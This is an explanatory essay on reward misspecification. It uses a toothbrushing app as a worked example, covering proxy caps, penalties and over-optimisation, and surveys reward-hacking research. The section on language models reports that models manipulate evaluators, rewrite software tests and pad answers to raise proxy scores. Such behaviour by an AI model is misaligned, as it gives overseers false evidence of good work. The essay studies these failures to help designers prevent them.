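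Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. The first is that if the learner's optimisation settles at a fixed state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, though that value may be tolerable. The second result assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of utility, however low, fully optimising the proxy brings utility to that level or below, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The assumption tends to hold when each attribute matters less, relative to the resources it uses, the more of it people already have.

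The assumptions are strong. The learner must push the proxy to its best possible value, and everything people value must compete for the same limited resources. Two minutes of brushing take very little from the rest of a person's life, so a brushing app's reward could leave out most of what its users value without affecting those things. But the app does compete for their attention and patience. If it is rewarded only for tonight's brushing, it may make them less willing to read tomorrow's prompt.

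The paper also considers two remedies. If the learner can hold every omitted attribute constant, a suitably chosen proxy rises only when overall utility does, but this is hard when the list of attributes is long and partly unknown. Alternatively, people can regularly revise the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement as long as the learner wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. Oralytics updated its policy every week, but this remedy requires people to update the reward.

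### Proxies that no learner could exploit

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy would be safe however the learner went about raising it. Let J₁(π) be the expected true reward of a policy π and J₂(π) its expected proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

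A proxy is hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If there is no such pair of policies, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it cannot lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2). Giving equal rewards for rooms of unequal value can also go wrong. Equal rewards are safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, equal rewards rank cleaning the attic and bedroom (true value 2.5) above cleaning only the kitchen (true value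 3).

Even the safe proxies stop being safe if the robot can act at random. One of them rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. A robot that cleans only the attic with probability one half, and otherwise cleans nothing, gets an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and does an expected 0.5 units of real good. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets no proxy reward but does 1 unit of good. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, although it does less good on average.

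Skalse and colleagues prove that when the learner can choose among all randomised policies, some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, unless the two rank every policy identically or one of them is the same for every policy and so gives no guidance. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the learner takes each action in each situation. Small changes in these frequencies can raise one weighted sum while lowering another, unless the two always rise and fall together. Limiting the learner to good or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because small changes are still possible within those limits. Useful proxies that avoid this problem are guaranteed to exist only when the set of policies is finite.

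Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the learner would never come across the policies that the proxy ranks wrongly, so a hackable proxy may do no harm in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts reward hacking only when the trained policy does worse than a base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict. Comparing the trained policy with a base policy is more useful for a health app because it shows whether patients would have been better off without the training.

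### Over-optimisation curves for language models

Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as optimisation continues. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices between pairs of answers, and used these as proxies.

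They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly, from about 5.9 at n = 1,000 to about 10 at n = 60,000.

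The gold reward, relative to its starting value, followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve has the same form as the brushing curve h(x), which has α = 1 and β = 1/300. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and comes back down more slowly. In both cases the proxy score keeps rising after the gold reward starts to fall, so a designer who sees only the proxy score can't detect the decline.

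Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted to all the data at once. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, which means less over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to the proxy's unreliable scores on answers unlike those it had learned from, rather than to ordinary noise. Larger language models did not over-optimise noticeably more, but the comparison covered only two sizes.

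Later work has found similar curves in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that learn from people's preferences without training a separate reward model. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. In the same experiments, correcting for answer length did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

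The original study left the effect of the amount of training data unclear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the average true reward a learner can gain:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, K is the KL divergence the learner may use, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given question. The formula treats optimisation as picking the best of many draws from a normal distribution. The expected best of n draws grows roughly as √(2 log n), and a larger K lets the learner choose from more draws. However, M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers, so going from a thousand to a million comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%, if p is not too small. Once K passes log(pM),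 further optimisation can add little and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward grew roughly with √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Log M fitted that proxy almost as well (0.990), but √(log M) fitted the larger ones better. The theory explains the fall in true reward less well than it explains why gains run out, because its ideal proxy gives each answer the best estimate of its true reward that the data allow, and maximising such a proxy never lowers the expected true reward. The researchers have not yet tested the result with human preferences or by training the language model itself.

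Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, now list manipulating the evaluator and rewriting software tests among the ways models gain reward. They propose that these behaviours and simpler ones, such as padding answers with extra words, all arise because designers compress many human aims into a single score and strong optimisation exploits what the score leaves out. This explanation helps organise the evidence but doesn't predict where the true reward will start to fall. The fall may also be abrupt, as in experiments cited by Skalse and colleagues, where the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed.

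### Stopping before the true reward falls

If the true reward rises and then falls during training, a designer could stop near the peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for choosing when to stop without observing the true reward. The paper also reports simulations of learners in small artificial environments with randomly generated true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of these experiments.

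Their explanation is geometric, and an invented example illustrates it. Suppose an app can send up to 12 prompts a week. Each morning prompt adds 1 unit of true benefit and 2 units of proxy reward, while each evening prompt adds 2 units of true benefit and 1 of proxy reward. Starting from no prompts, the learner changes its policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, adding two morning prompts for every evening one. When it reaches the limit, it is sending 8 morning and 4 evening prompts, for a true benefit of 16. It can then raise the proxy only by replacing evening prompts with morning ones, so it ends up sending 12 morning prompts, and the true benefit falls to 12.

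The true benefit rises for as long as the learner can move freely, because both kinds of prompt do some good. It falls after the learner reaches the limit and has to trade one kind for the other. The proxy also rises more slowly after that point, and this slowdown is the warning sign that Karwowski and colleagues use. Their rule is to stop when

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) × ‖R₁‖.

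Here R₁ is the proxy reward written as a list of numbers, (2, 1) in the example, and ‖R₁‖ is its length, √5 or about 2.24. θ is the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. The angle between (2, 1) and (1, 2) is about 37 degrees, which gives a threshold of 1.34. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance before the limit and 0.71 after it, so the rule stops the learner at the limit, where the true benefit is 16.

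The rule guarantees that the true reward won't fall during training, provided θ is large enough. A designer who assumed an angle of 10 degrees would set the threshold at 0.39, and the learner would continue to the worse policy. The designer can't work out the correct angle from the proxy alone, and needs some measurement of the true outcome or a good argument about how inaccurate the proxy could be.

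Stopping early can also mean a smaller gain. If the proxy in the example were exactly right, stopping at the limit would give up 4 of a possible 24 units. In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, stopping early prevented every fall in the true reward but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The method makes most sense where a fall would be dangerous and a smaller gain is acceptable. The designer also has to estimate how often the learner takes each action in each situation, which is much easier for a prompting app than for a language model.

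### How many ways the learner has to go wrong

The damage from an imperfect reward depends on how many options the learner has and how thoroughly it searches them, so these results don't imply that every such learner will eventually do harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyses the extreme case, in which an agent optimises a flawed objective over a very large set of possible outcomes and catastrophe becomes likely.

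A program that only decides whether to send a prompt is close to the other extreme. In a single situation, its policy is just the probability of sending. If prompts help, a proxy that exaggerates their benefit tenfold leads to the same policy as a perfect one. The proxy does damage only if it shows a benefit where there is harm, or the reverse. Suppose prompts reduce brushing by 2 seconds but the sensor records an increase of 3. The learner will send as many prompts as it can, losing up to 2 seconds of brushing per session. Further optimisation can't make that immediate loss larger.

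With several situations, the program can be wrong in each one, but it still chooses between only two actions each time. A language model writing a 100-word answer from a 50,000-word vocabulary has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers. Some may score well for reasons nobody thought of, and a stronger search is more likely to find them.

Planning ahead also increases the number of options. Oralytics makes 140 decisions for each person, so there are about 10⁴² possible sequences of sending and not sending. A contextual bandit doesn't compare these sequences. This may partly protect it from over-optimisation, which Karwowski and colleagues found was less severe in short-sighted learners. The drawback is that it doesn't account for habituation.

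## What does capping a measured quantity prevent?

A cap prevents a learner from earning more reward by pushing a measured quantity past a chosen level. This suits a quantity that does good only up to a point, and it limits how much one wildly wrong reading can distort training. But a cap doesn't penalise excess, and it can't make up for something the measure omits.

### The brushing score

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, define the app's target measure for each half-day as

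Q = min(B − P, 180).

B is how many seconds the person brushed, P is how many seconds they pressed too hard, and "min" takes the smaller number in the brackets. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 110, while 240 seconds of brushing without pressing too hard scores 180. Only the first brushing session in each half-day counts.

The formula subtracts P because Trella and colleagues consider lighter pressure part of healthy brushing, along with brushing for the 120 seconds that dentists recommend. They say they added the cap "to avoid optimizing for over-brushing". They left out even coverage of the mouth because that reading was often missing, and they would have had to guess a score or discard the session.

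Because the formula subtracts time spent pressing too hard before it applies the cap, a long session can cancel the penalty for hard brushing. A person who brushes for 300 seconds and presses too hard for 120 of them still scores the full 180. If the formula capped brushing time first, as min(B, 180) − P, that session would score 60.

### What the cap changes

Suppose one person brushes for 240 seconds in the morning and skips the evening, while another brushes for 120 seconds both times. Without a cap, each averages 120 seconds per session, so a learner that maximises this average would not favour the second pattern. With a cap of 180 seconds per session, the first person's average falls to 90 and the second's stays at 120. The cap only matters when a session exceeds it, so sessions of 180 and 60 seconds still have the same average as two of 120.

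The cap also affects who gets prompts. Suppose a prompt lengthens someone's sessions from 190 to 220 seconds. Without a cap, this would be a gain of 30 seconds, and the learner would send the prompt about as often as its settings allow. With the cap, the gain is zero because both durations are above it. Oralytics still sends a prompt roughly one time in three when the estimated gain is zero, and less often if a penalty applies.

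The invented benefit curve h(x) = x − x²/300, where x is seconds of brushing, peaks at 75 units after 150 seconds. If a learner could lengthen brushing at will, an uncapped reward would take it past 300 seconds, the point where the benefit falls to zero. A learner that stops at a cap of 180 seconds leaves people with a benefit of 72 units. A cap of 120 seconds gives the same benefit with a minute less brushing per session. In general, a cap set e seconds from the peak gives e²/300 units less than the maximum benefit, so an error of 30 seconds loses 3 units and an error of 90 seconds loses 27.

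This assumes that every session lasts as long as the cap, but people's sessions vary. Suppose half of a person's sessions are 40 seconds shorter than their average and half are 40 seconds longer. Under a cap of 180 seconds, the learner gains by raising the average until the short sessions last 180 seconds and the long ones last 260. The average benefit is then about 53. Under a cap of 120, the sessions last 120 and 200 seconds, and the average benefit is about 69. The best cap here is 110, well below the peak of the curve. Phone prompts can't control brushing this precisely, but the example suggests setting a lower cap when sessions vary a lot.

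A cap also reduces the damage from heavy-tailed errors. With such errors and no cap, the best-scoring of a million prompts truly added only 0.3 seconds on average. Suppose the designers count any measured effect above 20 seconds as 20 and pick at random among the prompts tied for first place. The winner then adds about 9 seconds, whether they try a thousand prompts or a million. If the errors follow a normal distribution, however, the same cap reduces the benefit. The winner adds about 13 seconds, compared with 23 for the best of a thousand prompts without a cap.

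### Gaps that a cap leaves open

A session of 400 seconds gets the same score as one of 180. On the invented curve, the longer session does harm (a benefit of −133, compared with 72 for the shorter one), but the reward would not steer the learner away from it. The designers might not notice the harm, because they judge the app by the same capped score. They would also need to look at the raw brushing times.

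The Oralytics cap is also 60 seconds above the recommended brushing time. Increasing someone's brushing from 120 to 180 seconds earns the same reward as getting someone who would have skipped brushing to brush for 60 seconds. On the invented curve, the first change adds no benefit and the second adds 48 units.

A cap on total time also cannot make people brush all their teeth. If the toothbrush recorded coverage reliably, the designers could cap the time counted for each of the four zones at 45 seconds and add up the results. Three minutes of brushing would then score 180 if spread evenly, but only 45 if spent on one zone.

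Some language-model rewards limit each part separately in this way. *TherapyGym* (2026), a system for training therapy chatbots, adds up scores for nine skills, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. Outstanding performance on one skill therefore can't make up for poor performance on all the others. A chatbot could still gain by improving a skill slightly while committing a safety failure, because each of four kinds of failure lowers the reward by 0.1, and one extra point on a skill's original six-point scale adds about 0.17.

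The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter rule. An answer earns 1 if it passes checks on format, length and novelty, and 0 if it fails any of them. Doing well on one check therefore can't make up for failing another, and exceeding a requirement earns nothing extra. But an answer that narrowly fails one check earns the same 0 as an answer that fails all three.

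### Logarithms, set points and clipped game scores

A designer can also make the reward level off gradually, or make it fall once the quantity passes some point. The table shows how much reward each extra minute of brushing earns under several rules, with the invented benefit for comparison. The logarithm's row uses different units, so its values can be compared with each other but not with those in other rows.

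| Rule | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 to 120 | 120 to 180 | 180 to 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Cap of 180 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Cap of 120 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithm, ln(x + 1) | 4.11 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Set point, −(x − 120)²/300 | 36 | 12 | −12 | −36 |
| Invented benefit, h(x) | 48 | 24 | 0 | −24 |

HeartSteps, an app that encourages people with mildly raised blood pressure to be more active, decides five times a day whether to suggest some activity. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) defines the reward as the logarithm of the number of steps the person takes in the 30 minutes after each decision. *Did we personalize?* (2023), a later analysis of the 91 users in the HeartSteps trial, describes the same reward.

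When the reward is the logarithm of the step count, equal percentage gains earn equal rewards, so going from 100 steps to 200 earns as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. More steps always earn more reward, but each extra step adds less than the one before. The designers chose the logarithm for a statistical reason, not to prevent too much exercise. *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health* (2019) explains that step counts are skewed, with a long tail of very high values that could otherwise dominate the averages.

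The logarithm changes the learner's objective. Suppose a person walks 100 steps in one half-hour and 1,000 in another, and under a new policy walks 200 and 700. The reward rises although the person walks 200 fewer steps in total. Results are also harder to interpret. The same paper estimates that a policy based on the person's location would raise the average logarithm from 2.96 to 3.16, and converts this into 22% more steps, or 55 more on an average of 248. That conversion assumes the percentage gain is the same in busy half-hours as in quiet ones.

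A logarithm also magnifies errors near zero. Liao and colleagues note that wristbands can count hand movements as steps. Zero has no logarithm, so a designer might add one to each count. Ten false steps in a half-hour of sitting still would then raise the reward by 2.4, while doubling a walk from 1,000 steps to 2,000 would raise it by only 0.7.

Liao and colleagues also describe a fitness study in which a learning algorithm set daily step goals to make the lowest daily count in the coming week as high as possible. A similar rule for brushing would score sessions of 240 and 0 seconds as 0, and two sessions of 120 seconds as 120.

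A set-point reward falls as the measured quantity moves away from a target in either direction. If the designers know the right target, this can work better than a cap. The invented benefit curve, h(x) = 75 − (x − 150)²/300, is a set-point rule with a target of 150. But a wrong target does more harm than a wrong cap. If the target is too low, the learner earns more reward by bringing people back down to it, whereas a cap at the same level only stops rewarding further improvement.

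Squaring the distance also gives unusual readings a lot of weight. The longest session in one of the earlier brushing studies scored 473 seconds. With a target of 120 seconds, that session would count against the learner more than eight missed sessions combined, even if the person had only forgotten to switch off the brush.

A very low cap can stop a program from distinguishing large gains from small ones. In 2015 the AI company DeepMind published a program that learned to play 49 Atari video games. The games score points on very different scales, so the researchers turned every gain into a reward of 1 and every loss into −1. This "reward clipping" let them use the same training settings for all the games, but it also changed what the program optimised. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a pellet is worth 10 points and eating a ghost at least 200, but both now earned a reward of 1. DeepMind later reported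 that programs trained this way ate pellets and did not chase ghosts. Similarly, if an app's reward for brushing were capped at one second, the app would learn to get people to start brushing, no matter how soon they stopped.

### Bounded rewards for language models

Language models can get high rewards for poor answers, so researchers have tried limiting the reward used in training. Wang and colleagues list such limits among the main remedies for over-optimisation, along with stopping training early and keeping the model close to its starting point.

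Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that the reward should have an upper limit, rise quickly at first and then level off. They found that a fixed cap, such as counting any score above 5 as 5, reduced reward hacking. Their preferred rule is an S-shaped curve:

training reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r₀)).

Here r is the reward model's score for the new answer, and r₀ is its score for the starting model's answer to the same question. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new answer is better. Training begins with r close to r₀, where the curve is steepest. Raising r from one point above r₀ to two points above adds 0.15 to the reward, but raising it from four points above to five adds only 0.01.

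Researchers trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, for one pass through about 33,000 examples. A second language model then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's, adjusting for length. A win rate of 50% means no overall change.

| Training reward | Win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before this training | 50% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
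| Score clipped to a band around its running average | 0% | 3,096 |
| Score rescaled between its lowest and highest values so far | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| S-shaped curve | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Models trained on the raw score wrote long answers that did not answer the question. For example, when asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with a trip to Las Vegas, one model described beaches and snorkelling but gave no prices. Models trained on the clipped score did no better, probably because the score's upper limit depended on the average. The limit rose as the scores rose, so the model could always gain by scoring higher.

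The gap between 0.1% and 70.8% exaggerates the benefit, because it compares the models at the end of training rather than at their best. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does little to improve the best result reached during training. It keeps results good for longer, which gives designers more time to stop. In their experiments, the training reward levelled off during this period, and designers could use that to decide when to stop without repeated outside tests.

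The benefit also depends on the model and the training method. With GRPO, a method that scores each answer relative to others for the same question, the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from about 68% to 52% on the raw score and to about 62% with the S-shaped curve. Fu and colleagues suggest that their rule mainly helps methods that train a second network to predict rewards, which GRPO doesn't do. The win rate may also have fallen because an S-shaped curve never becomes completely flat. GRPO divides differences in reward by their spread, so it can magnify the small differences that remain near the top. A fixed cap removes these differences by giving every answer above it the same reward.

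For another model, Qwen3-4B, the raw score caused no lasting problem under GRPO and ended slightly ahead, with a win rate of 84% against 81%. Language models judged the comparisons behind all these win rates. Two of the researchers checked 200 of the comparisons and agreed with the judge on about three-quarters.

### Where to set the cap

Ideally, a designer would set the cap at the level where further increases in the measure stop improving the true outcome. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call this level a proxy point and show one way to find it. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One proxy measured how closely the line matched the wording of a real reply, and another measured whether it had the same purpose, such as asking a question. An average of other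 text-quality measures stood in for the true outcome.

The researchers first trained the model on each of the two proxies alone and tracked the true measure during training. Both times, the true measure rose and then fell. The proxy's value when the true measure peaked was its proxy point. They then trained the model to bring both proxies to their proxy points and keep them there. When they set these targets 10% too low, the true measure rose faster at first but levelled off lower. Targets 10% too high led to over-optimisation.

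The best level for one proxy also depended on the other. Levels chosen together worked better than levels chosen separately. A cap on brushing time that works well on its own might need to change if the app also began to reward coverage.

Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a rule much like a plain cap, which raised both proxies but tried to keep either from exceeding its proxy point. It did worse than a rule that aimed for the points exactly, which they attributed to unstable training. A set-point reward with fixed weights also did worse, perhaps because the better methods adjusted the weights during training. These results come from one small model and one kind of conversation, so they are weak evidence about which rule would suit a health app.

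The method needs some measurements of the true outcome. These are easy to get when another program supplies them, but the designers of a brushing app would have to wait years for cavities to develop. They could instead measure plaque after people brush for different lengths of time, though plaque is itself a surrogate endpoint. The proxy point can also shift from one training run to the next. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) deals with this by repeating the search several times and using the most conservative result.

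Another approach is to check where the measure stops agreeing with an independent judge. Fu and colleagues found that their reward model's estimated probabilities roughly matched the judge's win rates up to about 0.8 and became less reliable above that. This suggests that rewards should level off around that point, even if nobody knows exactly where quality starts to fall.

Setting a cap too low can hide real improvements. If a prompt lengthens sessions from 130 seconds to 150, a learner with a cap of 120 scores both as 120 and can't learn that the prompt worked. It may then send fewer prompts or choose a worse one. It also can't identify which people respond best once they all score 120.

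Such sessions are common among people with electric toothbrushes, like those in Oralytics. DentistryIQ's *In Brief* reports a 2026 review in which users of powered brushes averaged 151.1 seconds and users of manual brushes 87.3. In the earlier 31-person study with the 473-second session, people did not brush in 53% of sessions, and the average score across all sessions was 62.75 seconds. When people did brush, they therefore averaged about 134 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 50. If those scores were roughly normally distributed, a cap of 120 seconds would give about six in ten of them the same score, and a cap of 180 would do so for fewer than two in ten.

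A lower cap would preserve the difference between brushing and not brushing, which matters most when people miss half their sessions. The Oralytics team did not test other caps in simulation. Trella and colleagues list the brushing score among the decisions they fixed in advance, using earlier data and expert advice. I think 180 seconds is a reasonable cap for a learner with so little data, but a gradual rule might be better. For example, each second could earn full credit up to 120 and a quarter of the credit from there to 180. The learner could then still detect improvements beyond two minutes, but the reward would favor getting people to two minutes first.

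## How can a penalty stand for harm that comes later?

A penalty can stand for later harm if it lowers the reward for sending a prompt by about as much as the prompt will reduce later brushing. Oralytics needs a correction like this because its learner, a contextual bandit, counts only the brushing session right after each decision. Suppose a prompt adds 20 seconds to tonight's brushing but irritates the person, who then brushes for 2 seconds less in each of the next 14 sessions. The prompt reduces total brushing by 8 seconds, but the bandit records a gain of 20 seconds and becomes more likely to send another prompt.

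Trella and colleagues assume that a prompt never shortens the brushing session right after it. If so, a bandit rewarded only for brushing quality will tend towards sending prompts as often as its settings allow.

Some evidence that frequent prompts do harm comes from HeartSteps, the physical activity app. In its first study, 37 sedentary adults used the app for 42 days, and five times a day the app either suggested some activity or did not, at random. Liao and colleagues report that the suggestions had less effect as the study went on. Suggestions that followed many others also seemed to have a smaller immediate effect, and people seemed to be less active afterwards. Because the timing of suggestions was random, it is unlikely that people received more of them in their less active weeks.

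### The Oralytics penalty

The training reward is

R = Q − C,

where Q is the capped brushing score and C is the penalty. C depends on two running averages over the last 14 decisions, which cover a week:

B̄ = c × Σ (13/14)^(j−1) × Q(j sessions ago)

Ā = c × Σ (13/14)^(j−1) × A(j sessions ago)

Both sums run from j = 1 to 14. A is 1 if the app sent a prompt and 0 if it did not. The constant c, about 0.11, makes the weights add up to 1, so B̄ lies between 0 and 180 and Ā between 0 and 1. The latest session counts about 2.6 times as much as the oldest, because Trella and colleagues expect recent prompts and recent brushing to predict later harm better than older ones.

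If the app sends a prompt, the penalty is

C = ξ₁ × 1[B̄ > 111 and Ā > 0.5] + ξ₂ × 1[Ā > 0.8].

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the app sends nothing, C is 0. The weights ξ₁ and ξ₂ set the size of each penalty, in the same units as the brushing score.

The ξ₁ penalty is based on the belief that people who already brush well get annoyed sooner, so it applies once they have received prompts at roughly half of their recent sessions. The ξ₂ penalty is based on the belief that anyone will tire of prompts at four out of five sessions. When both conditions hold, the two penalties are added together.

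The threshold of 111 seconds is the median length of a brushing session in the earlier study of 32 people. B̄ is an average over a week, including missed sessions, so someone who brushes for 150 seconds but misses three sessions in ten averages about 105 seconds and doesn't qualify as a good brusher under the formula.

The timing of prompts also matters. Six prompts in the last three days, with none in the four days before, give an Ā of 0.56, which is above the lower threshold of 0.5. Eight prompts in the first four days, with none in the next three, give only 0.44. One day without prompts brings anyone below 0.8, but after constant prompting it takes three days without prompts to get below 0.5.

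### Three people and two sets of weights

In 2022 the team planned to set both weights at 100. Trella and colleagues' description of the deployed algorithm gives the final values as ξ₁ = 80 and ξ₂ = 40. The table shows the penalty for sending a prompt to each of three invented people.

| Person | Recent brushing, B̄ | Recent prompts, Ā | Penalty as planned | Penalty as deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
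| Ana | 130 | 0.6 | 100 | 80 |
| Ben | 130 | 0.85 | 200 | 120 |
| Cara | 60 | 0.85 | 100 | 40 |

The brushing score cannot exceed 180, so Ben's planned penalty is larger than the most a prompt could add to the score. Even if a prompt turned a missed session into a perfect one, the training reward would be lower than if no prompt had been sent.

The deployed penalties are smaller, with ξ₁ cut from 100 to 80, but Ana and Ben would probably still not be worth prompting. If they would score about 130 without a prompt, a prompt can add at most 50, which is less than the ξ₁ penalty. Anyone else above the 111-second threshold who would brush about as well without a prompt can gain at most 69, so the penalty still effectively rules out prompting good brushers.

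The cut in ξ₂ matters more, as Cara's case shows. Before the trial, the team provisionally estimated that a prompt would add 53 seconds if the person had opened the app the day before and nothing otherwise. If Cara had opened the app, a prompt would be worth 13 under the deployed weights (53 − 40) and −47 under the planned ones (53 − 100).

### Why the team lowered the weights

The team reduced the weights after a 35-day pilot in which an early version of the program sent prompts to nine people. Participants who had recently received more prompts tended to brush for longer, which suggested that no penalty was needed. But the same data suggested that prompts reduced brushing in the session right after, which Trella and colleagues called "nonsensical". This made them doubt the pilot's other result, so they kept a penalty but chose smaller weights that still did well in simulation.

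Longer brushing among people with more prompts is weak evidence against habituation, because each prompt could still be losing its effect. The pilot analysis estimated that loss separately and found that the effect of a prompt fell by an average of 17 seconds across the nine participants when Ā rose from 0.5 to 1. Habituation would produce such a fall, but the estimates varied so much between people (a standard deviation of 69 seconds) that the true average could easily be zero. The team set the change to zero in the program's starting estimates because its standardised size was 0.14, below their cut-off of 0.15 for importance.

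The team also left the immediate harm estimated in the pilot out of the program's starting assumptions. For a morning session with both running averages in the middle of their range, the estimated effect of a prompt was −57 seconds if the person had not opened the app the day before. If they had, the estimate was 53 seconds higher, at about −5. The team replaced the −57 with zero because they reasoned that prompts should help or do nothing, but they kept the 53. For such a session, the program therefore began the trial with an estimated gain of 53 seconds when the person had opened the app the day before, although the pilot estimates add up to a small loss.

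Nine people are too few to show which figure is closer to the truth. If prompts do sometimes reduce the next session, though, a bandit can learn this directly because its model allows negative effects, so only the later harm needs a penalty.

### How the penalty replaces the future

The penalty has a counterpart in the Bellman equation, the standard rule for decisions that affect later ones. In it, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to.

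Let s be the present situation and S′ the next one. V*(s) is the total reward that a program can expect from situation s onwards if it always acts as well as possible. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A program that plans ahead compares two quantities:

- sending: E[Q | s, send] + γE[V*(S′) | s, send]
- not sending: E[Q | s, no prompt] + γE[V*(S′) | s, no prompt]

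It sends the prompt if the first quantity is larger, which means that

E[Q | s, send] − E[Q | s, no prompt] > η(s),

where

η(s) = γ(E[V*(S′) | s, no prompt] − E[V*(S′) | s, send]).

The left side of the inequality is the immediate gain from the prompt, and η(s) is the future reward lost by sending it. In the example of the irritating prompt, the immediate gain is 20 and, with γ = 1, η is 28, so a program that plans ahead would not send the prompt.

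A bandit treats the next situation as if it didn't depend on the action. The two expectations in η(s) are then equal, η(s) is zero, and the bandit favours sending whenever the immediate gain is positive. If it trains on R = Q − C instead, it favours sending when

E[Q | s, send] − E[Q | s, no prompt] > C(s).

C(s) replaces η(s). Trella and colleagues call C(s) a "crude proxy" for the delayed effect. Its advantage is that the program doesn't have to estimate V*. They also cite research showing that when data are scarce, a program can choose better actions with a discount factor below the true one. A bandit is the extreme case, with a discount factor of zero.

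Unlike a real η(s), the formula for C gives no penalty to a prompt sent when Ā is 0.45, even though that prompt brings the person closer to the point where prompts start to do harm. The bandit also doesn't factor in the penalty on tomorrow's prompt when it selects today's action, so the penalty discourages prompts above a threshold but not the earlier prompts that lead up to it.

C also doesn't depend on how much time is left in the trial. A prompt on the last evening can't affect any later session in the trial, so η(s) is zero if only those 70 days count. Ben's penalty would still be 120. This may be reasonable if the designers care about how people brush after the trial, but they didn't derive the formula from any estimate of that.

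Finally, C can never be negative, so the Oralytics reward cannot represent a prompt's benefit to later sessions. If prompts help people form a habit, they improve those sessions, and a program that plans ahead should send some prompts even when they don't improve tonight's session.

### Corrections that leave the best policy unchanged

A penalty can change which policy earns the most reward. If a person never tired of prompts and each one added 20 seconds of brushing, they would brush longest if the program sent as many as possible, but sending fewer would earn more reward after the penalty. If a person does tire of prompts, a program that planned ahead would count the harm twice, once through the shorter sessions that followed and once through the penalty.

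In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a correction that avoids this problem, called potential-based shaping. The designer assigns each situation a number Φ(s), its potential. Whenever the program moves from situation s to s′, the designer adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. The program gains the potential of each situation on arriving and loses it on leaving, so the terms cancel. Over a long run, the discounted total of these additions is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. (In a run of fixed length, this requires the final potential to be zero.) Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

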